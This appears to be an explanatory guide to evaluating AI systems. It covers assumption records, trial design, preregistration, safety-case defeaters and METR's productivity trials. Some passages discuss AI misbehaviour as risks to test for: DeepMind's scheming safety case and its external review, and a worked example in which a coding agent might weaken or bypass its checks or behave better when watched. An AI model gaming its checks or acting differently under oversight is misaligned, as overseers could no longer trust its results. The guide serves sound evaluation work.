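*Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* (2026) argues that medical researchers should use benchmarks to find promising models, never to justify deploying them. A low score can save the cost of a trial. If a model given full information chose the right care from five options only 20% of the time, it would do no better than guessing, and a health service could reject it immediately.

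A trial is worth paying for when its result could change an expensive decision and no cheaper check would answer the same question. Suppose a health service is about to launch a chatbot and estimates a 30% chance that it will do £5 million of harm. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the harm would prevent an average loss of £1.2 million (0.3 × 0.8 × £5 million). The trial's net value is that amount minus the costs of running it, of delaying a chatbot that works, and of wrongly rejecting one.

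Trials vary widely in how much money and time they need. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 for the final sample, on top of the cost of the doctors, researchers and software. Hong and colleagues needed more than 22,000 hours of participants' time in a laboratory. A health service could therefore start with written scenarios and move to real patients only if the results were good.

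The manager in the software example may not need a randomized trial. The model's patches would go into the billing system with no user in between, so the company could have the model write patches for a month of real bug reports while programmers review each one before installing it. This would show how often the patches fail on the company's own bugs and how much damage the failures would have done. Raman and colleagues suggest that coding tests already represent use well, but maintainers have rejected patches that passed SWE-bench's tests, so the company has good reason to check. A claim that the model makes programmers faster would call for a trial like those METR has run with software developers, because it depends on how programmers work with the model.

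### What trials assume

Random assignment makes the groups similar on average before a trial starts, but problems can still arise afterwards. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects 33 recommendations and lists many ways such trials go wrong.

One assumption is that people in the control group don't use AI. Suppose a model raises success from 40% to 60%, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it. The control group's success rate rises to 45%, and the measured benefit shrinks from 20 points to 15. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's computers, but 4 of the 76 people without models still reported using AI occasionally. Leaving those four out didn't change the conclusions.

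The guidelines also recommend fixing the model's version so that the treatment doesn't change during the trial. Hong and colleagues instead added new models as they came out, including ChatGPT-5. This is closer to what a real novice could use, but the result can't be attributed to any particular set of models.

Blind ratings can also fail. For the first few weeks in Nigeria, a software error always showed physicians the unassisted plan first. Abaluck and colleagues therefore analysed ratings from only the later 491 of their 660 patient visits.

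Small trials often can't reliably detect the effects they are meant to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 47% to 57%, a trial needs about 390 people per group at the usual 5% significance level. The guidelines recommend a stricter level of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, which raises the number needed to about 660 per group. By that standard, even the best result for models in the biology trial is only suggestive. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of the others (*P* = 0.025).

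Before collecting data, researchers following the guidelines list their assumptions, the likely failures and how they would detect each one. For a medical chatbot, one entry might be "participants leave out important symptoms", which the researchers could check by comparing each participant's first message with the scenario. The guidelines are new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them produces better trials.

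They also offer a standard form for stating a trial's result that includes the people, the AI, the comparison, the outcome and the period. For the medical trial, it might read: "Among UK adults working through written scenarios in autumn 2024, access to one of three chatbots lowered the odds of naming a relevant condition by about 43% (95% range 31% to 53%), compared with their usual sources." A health service considering a 2026 model for real patients can then see that its model, patients and setting would all differ from those in the trial.

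## Writing an assumption record

UK government analysts keep an assumptions log, which is much like an assumption record. According to *The AQuA Book* (2025), the Government Analysis Function's official guidance on quality, they should describe each assumption, quantify its effect and reliability, and note when and why they made it and who signed it off. An AI evaluator should also write down what result would show that the assumption is false.

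### What goes into an entry

Suppose a company requires a coding agent to pass on 72% of attempts and is about to reject one that managed 70%. Somebody suspects that the automatic checks are too strict. The entry might look like this:

| Field | Example | Reason for the field |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Fewer than 5% of the rejected patches are correct | People can test a sentence that could be false |
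| Inference it supports | Scoring | Readers can see which later steps depend on it |
| What changes if it fails | The agent may meet the 72% requirement after all | This shows whether the assumption is load-bearing |
| Present evidence | Two programmers read 12 rejected patches and found none correct | Readers can tell evidence from opinion |
| Test and refuting result | Recheck 60 random rejections; seven or more correct patches refute the assumption | Nobody can explain away a bad result afterwards |
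| Trigger | Someone changes the checks | Old evidence may not apply to new checks |
| Owner | Mara | One named person has to act |
| Date | 5 October | Readers can see whether the evidence is older than a change |
| Status | Untested | Readers can find the open questions quickly |

The 5% figure is based on the company's decision about the agent. If 5% of the rejected patches were correct, the pass rate would rise from 70% to 71.5%, which is still below the company's requirement. If 10% were correct, it would rise to 73%, and the company would be rejecting an agent that met the requirement.

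An assumption is "supported" or "refuted" when its test gives the result the evaluator specified in advance for that status. It is "weakened" when the result falls between the two, or when new evidence counts against an assumption that earlier tests supported.

Best Practice and Impact's *Assumptions and decision log guide*, a draft for UK government analysts, adds a field for other assumptions that an entry depends on. The field is worth copying because two assumptions that rely on the same programmers' judgment can both be wrong if that judgment is wrong. The Society for Risk Analysis' *Analysis Quality Test Battery* (2019) asks whether analysts have listed important assumptions and their implications in language clear to decision makers. For a manager, "we would reject a good agent" is clearer than "the grader has a high false-negative rate".

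### Wording that can fail

The assumption "the grader is accurate" can't be shown to be false unless its author specifies how accurate the grader needs to be. If programmers find three mistakes in 60 grades, the author can reply that this is accurate enough. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a guide to setting out safety arguments, lists words that mean little until someone defines them in verifiable terms, including "appropriate", "effective" and "normal". AI evaluators could add "representative" and "realistic".

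| Cannot fail | Can fail |
|---|---|
| The grader is accurate | Fewer than 5% of the rejected patches are correct |
| The tasks are representative | Fewer than 10% of last year's bugs are of a kind that the test leaves out |
| We elicited the agent's full ability | Doubling the token budget raises the pass rate by less than three points |
| The agent behaves normally under test | Removing the signs of a test changes the rate of rule-breaking by less than two points |

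Under the standard, each statement should also make only one claim. "The tasks are new to the agent and typical of our work" makes two, so if the evidence supports one and refutes the other, no single status fits the entry. A statement shouldn't be too weak, either. "Some rejected patches are wrong" is almost certainly true, but it doesn't support any decision.

### The rule of three

If 5% of the rejected patches were correct, a random sample of 60 would have a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of containing no correct patches. An evaluator who finds none in 60 can therefore be 95% confident that less than about 5% of the rejected patches are correct.

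For a sample of *n*, the upper limit *p* is the rate at which a clean sample would have a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *n* is more than about 30, *p* is close to 3/*n*, which gives the rule its name. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting keyhole operations without any disasters. No patient in the published series they examined died or lost a limb because of a damaged blood vessel, but the smallest series was still consistent with a 12% risk.

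If one of the 60 rejected patches turns out to be correct, the best estimate of the rate is 1.7%, but the 95% upper limit rises to about 8%. *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable* gives upper limits of 3.00, 4.74 and 6.30 events for zero, one and two observed events, and 4.74 divided by 60 is 7.9%. One wrong rejection doesn't refute the assumption, but the evaluator can no longer say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. To say that, the evaluator would need a sample of about 95 rejected patches with only one correct.

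The same table gives a lower limit of 3.29 for seven events, which is 5.5% of 60, so seven correct patches would refute the assumption. The same cut-offs work for other limits if the evaluator divides three by the limit to get the sample size. Zero cases support the assumption, seven or more refute it, and anything in between is inconclusive.

A grader that makes occasional mistakes can easily fail a test that rechecks 60 rejections and allows no errors. If 2% of its rejections are wrong, it has a 30% chance of passing. With 200 rechecks, the evaluator could allow up to four wrong rejections, and the same grader would pass about 63% of the time.

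The rule also requires a random sample of independent cases. Five attempts at one task all go through the same checks, so the evaluator should sample at most one rejection per task.

### Ranking the entries

Evaluators should rank entries by how much each assumption affects the decision and how doubtful it is. To judge the effect, they replace the assumption with the worst value they find plausible and see whether the decision changes. To judge the doubt, they look at how good the evidence is. The template *Assumptions and caveats log* gives each assumption separate red, amber or green ratings for quality and impact. Separate ratings help because an important assumption with good evidence needs different treatment from a trivial one with none.

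An evaluator should test assumptions with high consequence and high doubt before anyone makes the decision. Those with high consequence and low doubt stay in the record with a trigger for review, since the evidence may go out of date. The others don't need a test.

Coarse risk ratings can fail to show which assumptions to check first. In Best Practice and Impact's *Example assumptions log*, which illustrates the draft guide, 8 of the 11 entries have a high risk score. An analyst with time to check only two would have to choose among those eight some other way, such as by estimating how much money would be lost if each one were wrong.

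There is no established number of entries to keep. The Government Analysis Function wants effort to be proportionate to the risk and complexity of the analysis. For an ordinary business decision, seven or eight full entries can cover every inference, and a manager will probably read them all. The evaluator can list the remaining assumptions separately, with a line on why each matters less, so that a reviewer can disagree. A system that could kill people would need a much longer record.

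### Assumptions and defeaters in safety arguments

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety engineers have drawn diagrams of these arguments since the early 1990s, when researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), partly from Toulmin's work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

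In a GSN diagram, a rectangle contains a claim, called a goal, and arrows connect it to the narrower claims that support it. Circles at the bottom refer to evidence. An assumption goes in an oval marked "A" and applies to everything below the point where the engineer attaches it. In one of the standard's examples, engineers argue that a system is safe because they have eliminated every hazard, assuming they have identified all credible hazards.

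The GSN standard defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". This is narrower than a validity assumption, which may have plenty of evidence. An evaluator drawing a GSN diagram should therefore put a tested assumption in a rectangle, with its evidence underneath. The remaining ovals then show which parts of the argument have no evidence.

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the argument. It can rebut a claim by supporting the opposite, as when an incident report describes a failure that engineers claimed never happened. It can also undercut the reasoning behind a claim, as when someone infers that a car is speeding because it is travelling at 80 mph, then learns that it is on a private road. In a coding test, a bad patch that passed the checks rebuts the claim that all passing patches work. Finding out that the agent could edit the checks undercuts the claim,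 because the patches might all work, but passing the checks no longer shows that they do.

Engineers mark a defeated element with a cross, then judge how its defeat affects the claims that depend on it. A claim with two other good supports may still hold. They can also accept a defeater as a residual doubt and leave it visible in the diagram.

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows why the supporting assumptions need this scrutiny. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). It reasoned that the model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and awareness of its own situation to do so, and tests indicated that it did not have both.

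In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) looked for defeaters at every step of the safety case's argument. One premise was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. As counterexamples, they cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, and a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital that lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012.

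The CrowdStrike case is a strong objection because a single bad change got past ordinary controls without any stealth. The Knight Capital case is weaker because its loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, so neither shows how easily someone could do such damage deliberately without being noticed.

DeepMind had listed some defeaters itself, but Barrett and colleagues found no estimate of the risk these left and no explanation of why that risk was acceptable. They also wanted DeepMind to say what behaviour would make the safety case invalid. The record's fields for consequences and refuting results would have prompted DeepMind to supply much of this.

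*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents an example safety case that builds on DeepMind's argument and includes a table of defeaters. For each defeater, the table lists the claim it challenges, its severity and whether it is still open. One defeater is that two claims depend on the same kind of proxy evaluation, so they don't support each other independently. Another is that working with the agent may change employees' behaviour in ways nobody can foresee. The table lists this one as high severity and still open, with a note that more evidence can't resolve it, so somebody has to decide whether to accept the doubt.

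Many of the defeaters would invalidate an argument based only on the model's inability. They matter less in this case, which also relies on oversight and other safeguards. An evaluator should therefore judge how much the whole argument would be affected if an assumption were false.

### A worked record

Suppose the company in the software example now has a narrower plan. For three months, it would install an agent's patches for minor billing bugs without review if they pass the automatic checks. A review costs $60, and the billing manager thinks the average bad patch costs $600 to fix. Dropping reviews therefore saves money only if fewer than 10% of the installed patches are bad.

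The evaluator ran the agent once on each of 300 old bugs, and 240 patches passed. On 5 October, before running any further tests, the team wrote these entries:

| Entry | Assumption | Inference | What changes if it fails | Evidence on 5 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Grading | Fewer than 5% of passing patches are bad | Scoring | At 10%, dropping reviews saves nothing | Programmers rechecked 20 and found none bad |
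| 2. Grading | Programmers who recheck patches miss fewer than 10% of bad ones | Scoring | Entries 1 and 6 lose their evidence | None |
| 3. Exposure | Deleting the original fixes from the project's history lowers the pass rate by less than 10 points | Generalization | Passes may be copies, and new bugs have no fix to copy | The code is private, but the agent could read the history |
| 4. Elicitation | The agent has the same tools in use as in the test, and at least as much time | Extrapolation | The agent will do worse in use | Both set-ups came from one template |
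| 5. Behaviour under test | The agent weakens or bypasses the checks in fewer than 1% of real fixes | Extrapolation | A pass no longer shows that a patch works | No cases in the 240 passing runs |
| 6. Statistics | Fewer than 10% of passing patches are bad in each of the software's four modules | Generalization | The company leaves that module out | None |
| 7. Use | Fewer than 10% of real reports lack the steps that reproduce the bug | Extrapolation | The agent gets harder reports than in the test | Every report in the test had the steps |
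| 8. Use | The average bad patch costs less than $600 to put right | Decision | The acceptable rate of bad patches falls below 10% | The billing manager's estimate |

The 5% limit in entry 1 is half the break-even rate, so the agent can do somewhat worse in use than in the test and still break even. Entry 4 covers the risk that the agent has more help in the test than it will have at work, which would mislead this company. The usual worry about elicitation is that the agent has too little help in the test.

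The team also wrote down the tests in advance, and filled in the last column on 2 November:

| Entry | Test | Supports it | Refutes it | Trigger | Owner | Status on 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recheck 60 random passes | None bad | 7 or more bad | The checks change | Mara | Weakened: 1 bad |
| 2 | Hide 30 known bad patches among those to recheck | None missed | 7 or more missed | New people do the rechecking | Mara | Supported: none missed |
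| 3 | Delete the fixes and rerun all 300 bugs | 95% range for the drop is below 10 points | Range is above 10 points | The test environment changes | Tom | Supported: drop of 2 points (range −3 to 7) |
| 4 | Compare the two set-ups line by line | Nothing is missing or more restricted in use | Any tool is missing or any limit is lower in use | Someone changes either set-up | Tom | Supported: no differences |
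| 5 | Read every change to the checks in the next 300 real fixes | No cases | 7 or more cases | The agent's version changes | Lena | Untested |
| 6 | Recheck 30 random passes from each module | None bad in any module | 7 or more bad in one module | A module gets a major rewrite | Mara | Weakened: 2 bad in the tax module, none elsewhere |
| 7 | Read 30 recent reports | All have the steps | 7 or more lack them | The report form changes | Raj | Refuted: 11 lack them |
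| 8 | Work out the cost of the last 40 bad patches for minor bugs | 95% range is below $600 | Range is above $600 | The refund policy changes | Raj | Untested |

This record doesn't support installing patches without reading them. More than a third of the real reports in the sample lack information that every report in the test contained, so the test provides little evidence of how the agent would handle them. The rate of bad patches could be as high as 8% overall, which is uncomfortably close to 10%, and about 20% in the tax module.

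The company could instead have the agent write patches only for reports that include the steps, leave out the tax module, and keep reviewing every patch for now. This would also provide evidence for entries 5 and 8, though the evidence for entry 5 would be imperfect because the agent might behave better if it can tell that programmers are reading its work.

### Common faults

Some entries only restate the method. "The agent gets one attempt at each bug" describes the protocol, and is true as long as the evaluators followed it. The assumption is the reason a single attempt supports the claim, such as "The company will install the agent's first patch".

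Other entries omit the result that would refute the assumption. The first entry in Best Practice and Impact's *Example assumptions log* is "We assume that the dataset is representative of the population." Its quality is rated green, which the log's key defines as based on validated data, but its listed basis is "Team opinion". The log has a date for the next review but no column for the result that would change the rating, so the reviewer wouldn't know what to look for. The second and ninth entries also depend on each other, so it's unclear which to check first. These entries are only illustrations in a draft, but people tend to copy examples.

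The hardest fault to see in an assumption record is that it lists only assumptions that have support. If the team had stopped after entries 2, 3 and 4, every recorded assumption would have had support, and the plan would have looked safe. The Safety-Critical Systems Club warns that a good case "cannot be selective in the arguments and evidence it presents".

One remedy is to require at least one entry for every inference, including the decision. Another is to ask a colleague to argue against deployment and add the assumptions they would attack. Because authors tend to look for evidence that supports their own case, Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

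### What to commit to before seeing the results

If the team had not written down its cut-offs, it could have reported one bad patch in 60 as "98% accurate" and moved on. Researchers who run experiments on people often prevent this by preregistering, which means publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues that experiments on AI need this even more, because trying another prompt takes seconds and costs pennies.

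Vaccaro used anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to drift towards a number just seen, to simulate the problem. She produced 2,430 versions of the experiment by varying the model, the prompts, the treatment of outliers and other choices. Depending on the version, a researcher could have concluded that language models show strong anchoring, no anchoring or the opposite effect.

Drawing on Vaccaro's template, an evaluator can commit to the following:

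- the claim, the decision it is meant to support, and the result that would change that decision
- the exact version of the system, the full text of its instructions, its tools and its budget
- the grader, including the version and prompt if it is a model
- the size of each sample, how to draw it, and which runs to exclude, such as crashes
- the results that would support or refute each assumption
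- how many prompts, models and settings the team has already tried

The last item is easy to leave out. Trying 15 prompts before choosing one is often a sensible way to develop a test, but readers need to know about it, because the team may have picked the prompt that gave the answer it wanted.

The sample size needs to be fixed in advance because extending the sample after seeing a result makes a falsely reassuring conclusion more likely. After finding one bad patch in 60, Mara might check another 35, find no more, and report one in 95, which would seem to put the rate below 5%. If the true rate were exactly 5%, this two-stage approach would give a falsely reassuring result about 7% of the time, instead of the intended 5% or less. The difference is small, but every further extension adds to it. She can still check more patches if she says that she decided to after seeing the first result.

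A team can also commit to the wording of its conclusions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, specified in advance which results would falsify which statements in its abstract. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether an evaluation's developers publicly registered its scope, intended claims and methods before they built it.

Preregistration works less well if the team can secretly run the test first. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest committing to an analysis and then running it on the next suitable model released, which nobody can have tried yet. They used two tasks in which the effect did not exist and looked for prompts and settings that made it appear anyway. Seven configurations produced a false effect with the previous model, and in the preregistered test six of them did not produce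 one with the new model. Some of the original effects may have been luck, since a shift of three percentage points was enough to count. This casts more doubt on why the method works than on whether it works, because the method removes lucky results too.

A company deciding whether to deploy a particular agent can't wait for the next one, but it can develop its test on an older version, settle every item in the list above, and then run the test once on the version it wants to use. If something unforeseen happens, such as a server failure halfway through, the team can change the plan, but it should record the date and the reason and report the results with and without the change. Best Practice and Impact recommends keeping the log alongside the code in Git, which stores every past version, so that a reviewer can see which entries the team changed after the results came in.

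## Revisiting the record when evidence changes

A status such as "supported" describes the evidence on one date. The developer may later update the model, someone may find a better way to prompt it, or a company may use the score for a decision that the evaluator never considered. The evaluator has to decide in advance which changes should prompt a review of the record.

### Assumption-based planning

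RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for this while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) set out five steps in *Assumption-Based Planning*:

1. Identify the assumptions whose failure would significantly change the plan.
2. Find the vulnerable ones, which a plausible event could make false during the period that the plan covers.
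3. Define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate a change in an assumption's vulnerability.
4. Define shaping actions, which help to keep an assumption true (or occasionally to make it fail, if that would be better).
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Dewar's 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, applies these steps to a dinner on a restaurant patio. A forecast of rain is a signpost, reserving a table is a shaping action, and asking to borrow a neighbour's car in case yours breaks down is a hedging action. An evaluator with unpublished benchmark items can keep them on a closed server (shaping), watch for models that reproduce the items' wording (a signpost), and write a reserve set now (hedging).

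An assumption can be vulnerable even when there is little reason to doubt it now. "No model has seen these items" may be certain on the day the evaluator writes them and probably false a year after publication. Such an assumption needs a trigger (the record's term for a signpost), even if the current evidence for it is excellent.

Dewar and colleagues want signposts to be unambiguous and hard to fake. Participants in an Army workshop could not find a single event that would clearly show the Army losing its main role in keeping world order. Signposts for military technology were easier to find, because a rival usually demonstrates a weapon some time before deploying it. Similarly, an evaluator can treat a published prompting method that raises scores on harmless tasks as a warning before anyone tries it on dangerous ones. A developer's description of an update as "minor" is a poor signpost,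 because the developer may want to avoid another test.

The evidence that this method works is mostly anecdotal. In late 2000, Dewar's team pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans assumed continued economic growth, and the market fell before the company had fully considered a downturn. Such stories make the method look sensible, but they can't show how many surprises it prevents.

### Choosing triggers

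Five kinds of events deserve a trigger in most evaluations. The thresholds below are examples, and an evaluator should adjust them to the claim.

| Event | Assumption at risk | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|
| New model generation | The grader, budget and signs of a test affect the new model as they did the old one | The developer releases a new version |
| New use of an old score | The score supports this decision too | Someone cites the score for a decision not named in the record |
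| Score near its ceiling | Failures show the model's limits | The model fails fewer than twice as many items as the estimated number of faulty ones |
| Disagreement between evaluators | Both measured the same thing | Results differ by more than twice the standard error of the difference |
| Incident | The system behaves in use as it did in the test | Something happens that the claim implied was very unlikely |

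A rule to review the record whenever a new model is tested might have made AISI reconsider open internet access sooner. Faulty tasks can also lower the ceiling on scores. Suppose 15 of a benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty. A model that scores 94% fails 30 tasks, so the faulty ones could account for half its failures.

A trigger doesn't show that an assumption is false. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard expected of an employee. These results are compatible, since a model can lead an index and still fall short of a fixed standard. But a manager who had treated the index as evidence that a model could replace an employee should recheck that assumption.

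### A score that later crossed a danger threshold

Suppose a developer will release a model without extra safeguards only if it succeeds on fewer than 20% of attempts at a set of dangerous tasks. The model scores 14%, and the developer releases it. Four months later, a researcher publishes a prompting method that multiplies the success rate on similar tasks by 1.6. If the method works as well on the dangerous tasks, the model's score would rise to 22.4%, and it would no longer qualify for release without extra safeguards, although the model itself has not changed.

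The developer could have calculated a trigger before the release. A method that raises the success rate from 14% to more than 20%, a relative increase of about 43%, would overturn the decision. Sampling error makes the margin smaller. If the 14% came from 200 independent attempts, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 18.8%, and a relative increase of just over 6% would take it past 20%.

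Multiplying the old score gives only a forecast. The same factor would turn a score of 70% into an impossible 112%, so it can't apply to every score. If the method instead multiplied the odds of success by 1.6, the new rate would be 20.7%. Either forecast is a good reason to rerun the test with the new method before making another decision.

As a shaping action, the developer could have paid a second team to improve the prompts before release. As a hedge, it could have built the safeguards anyway and left them switched off. That hedge would not work for a model whose weights people can download, because the developer can't add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded.

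### Finding the assumption that failed

A surprising score, like a failed prediction in Duhem's argument, doesn't show which assumption is false, so people may reject whichever one is most convenient to reject. A developer that wants to keep selling the model might blame the new team's grader, while a critic might blame the original prompts.

Suppose the second team did get 22.4%, but with new prompts, a new grader and a later version of the model. It should first repeat the original test exactly. If the result is no longer about 14%, something else has changed, perhaps in how the provider serves the model, and the old number is a poor baseline. If it is, the team can change the grader, the prompts and the version one at a time, and then in pairs if no single change explains the gap. AISI's replays of its hacking incident similarly separated the effect of correcting the model's beliefs from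 the effect of forbidding the attack.

Evaluators sometimes change so much at once that they can't fully explain the results. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) describes an apparently large fall in reading scores among 9- and 17-year-olds, but a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. An expert panel blamed changes in the test's design and administration, according to Education Week's *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (1988). One member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, argued that the declines were real.

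A later analysis concluded that the fall probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. It still estimated a slight decline at every age, so Chall may have been partly right. Officials again decided not to report the 1986 results (Education Week, 1990). If NAEP had also given the old version to a random group of pupils in 1986, it could have separated a change in reading from a change in the test.

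### METR's productivity trials

METR's trials of AI tools for programmers are a good example of an assumption that became false over time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, which recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task.

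Across 246 tasks between February and June 2025, allowing programmers to use AI increased the time they needed by 19% (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five and against six, and the other ten remained unclear. One of the ten was that programmers who relied heavily on AI might refuse to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without it. Nobody had raised this during recruitment, but one participant later said it made them unlikely to join another such study, which was an early signpost in RAND's terms.

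Another participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, described holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The participant also warned that anyone still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. By then, more programmers were using agents that could carry out whole tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reported that more programmers were refusing to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were withholding some tasks. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

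Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because it happens after the programmer has chosen which tasks to submit. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 80% on the other four, which is 38% overall. A perfectly run trial will show a saving of 27.5% if the programmer withholds two of the four, and 10% if the programmer withholds all four.

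In the raw results of the second trial, AI appeared to save the returning programmers 18% of their time (with an interval from a 38% saving to a 9% loss) and the new programmers 4% (from a 15% saving to a 9% loss). METR (2026) concluded that AI probably helped programmers more than it had in early 2025, but that the data were "only very weak evidence" for how much more.

That conclusion seems right. The tools had improved between the trials, but METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and programmers running several agents at once found it hard to report their time. Withholding the tasks that benefit most from AI should make AI look less useful, so it doesn't explain well why AI looked more useful in the second trial. Better tools are a more plausible explanation. METR thinks people dropped out or withheld tasks mainly because they expected more of AI, but it can't cleanly separate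 this from the effect of the pay cut. It could separate the two by randomly offering half of the next group $150 an hour and the other half $50.

METR listed six other ways to study productivity, each with its own assumptions. Assigning each programmer to use AI for everything or nothing would reduce the bias from programmers choosing which tasks to include, but even more people might refuse to join. Setting the tasks in advance would prevent programmers from withholding them, but the tasks might not resemble their usual work.

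Transcripts of people working with AI have the opposite bias to the second trial. They leave out tasks people do without AI, so METR thinks the time savings in them overstate the overall gain. Surveys avoid both problems but depend on people's judgement, which was badly wrong in the first trial. In METR's May 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier result.

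METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a program for training a model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. But the new design supports a different claim, because it compares two models on one task and can't show how much time either saves compared with no AI.

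### Choosing a response

METR narrowed its claim and started to fix its method. That is usually the best response when the existing data still support a useful claim and people still need an answer to the original question.

If only the grading was wrong, the evaluator can often recompute old scores from saved outputs, which is much cheaper than running the models again. This is a good reason to save every output. Rescoring doesn't work when the fault was in the prompts, the tools or the time limit. In the invented danger test, the old transcripts can't show what the model would have done with better prompts, so the developer has to rerun the test.

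An evaluator should withdraw a claim if no useful version of it has enough support, as NAEP did when it withheld its 1986 reading results. Withdrawing the claim that reading has declined sharply does not show that reading has stayed the same. Similarly, a developer that withdraws the claim that its model is below a danger threshold has not shown that the model is above it, but losing the evidence for the claim may be enough reason to restore the safeguards.

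Retiring a test makes sense when repairs keep failing, when the items have leaked, or when the test no longer separates the systems people want to compare. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores for reasons like these. A retired test may still help check whether an update has broken something that used to work.

### Correcting the claims that used the result

Other people's claims don't change when an evaluator corrects a result. Fortune presented METR's first trial as a challenge to the idea that AI makes workplaces more efficient, although the trial covered only 16 experienced programmers on projects they knew well. After the 2026 update, people posted that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026) pointed out in *METR's developer productivity research* that METR had called the data unreliable.

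Evaluators can make corrections easier by keeping a list of every decision, report and later calculation that uses a score. When an assumption fails, they go through the list and ask whether each claim depends on it. Suppose the developer in the danger example used the 14% score in three places:

- It decided to release the model without safeguards. That decision needs the rate to be below 20%, so the developer must reopen it immediately.
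- It told customers that the model was safer than its predecessor, which had scored 18%. If the new prompts also multiply the predecessor's success by 1.6, its rate becomes 28.8% and the order stays the same. The developer has to rerun both models to find out.
- It reported that the model had completed one particular task. Better prompts don't affect that claim.

The developer should then notify the people responsible for each affected claim and search for unreported outside uses. It should put a dated correction at the top of the original report and keep the old number visible, so that readers who see the 14% figure elsewhere can recognise it.

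A correction in a footnote is easy to miss. In METR's first trial, the only programmer who reported more than 50 hours' experience with the coding tool Cursor seemed to work faster with AI. After publication, a second programmer said they had misreported their experience and also had more than 50 hours. Adding their tasks reduced the group's estimated speed-up from roughly 25% to roughly zero. Becker and colleagues explained this in a footnote but left the chart unchanged to keep the method consistent, so anyone who copies only the chart will repeat the outdated estimate.

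### Refusing to score unsupported cases

Sometimes the right response is to give no score. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (Zhu and Chang, September 2026) proposes a protocol for systems whose behaviour determines what an evaluator can observe. Suppose an agent has a chance to lie in 40 of 100 runs and lies in four of them. Reporting a rate of 4% would treat the other 60 runs as evidence of honesty. The evaluator should report a rate of 10% for the 40 runs that tested honesty and list the other 60 separately as untested.

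Under the protocol, the evaluator refuses to score cases with too little data, reports each conclusion separately instead of combining them into one pass or fail, and refreshes the reference data when conditions change. Zhu and Chang tested it on 72 simulated cases, covering 24 components at three levels of demand. They excluded 17 cases for lack of reference data and one more after comparing new data with the reference, which left 54. None of the 20 components in those cases produced a false sign of a fault. By the calculation behind the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 13.9%, below the 20% limit they had set in advance.

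The simulator also had a detector for changed conditions, which used reference data from the middle level of demand. In 45 batches of data without faults, it raised 29 alarms: none in the 15 batches at the middle level, 15 alarms at the low level and 14 at the high level. Demand had changed, so most of the alarms indicated that the detector needed new reference data. Counting them all as false detections of faults would give a misleading false-alarm rate of 64%.

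This is useful evidence that the refusal rules can work as designed, but only in one simulator, with thresholds chosen for that simulator. Zhu and Chang barely tested the refresh step. They gave the program the original reference data again, so its reference could not change, and the test showed only that the step ran. They also warn that refusals may concentrate on rarely used components, which would leave some users' problems permanently untested.

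### Comparability and correction

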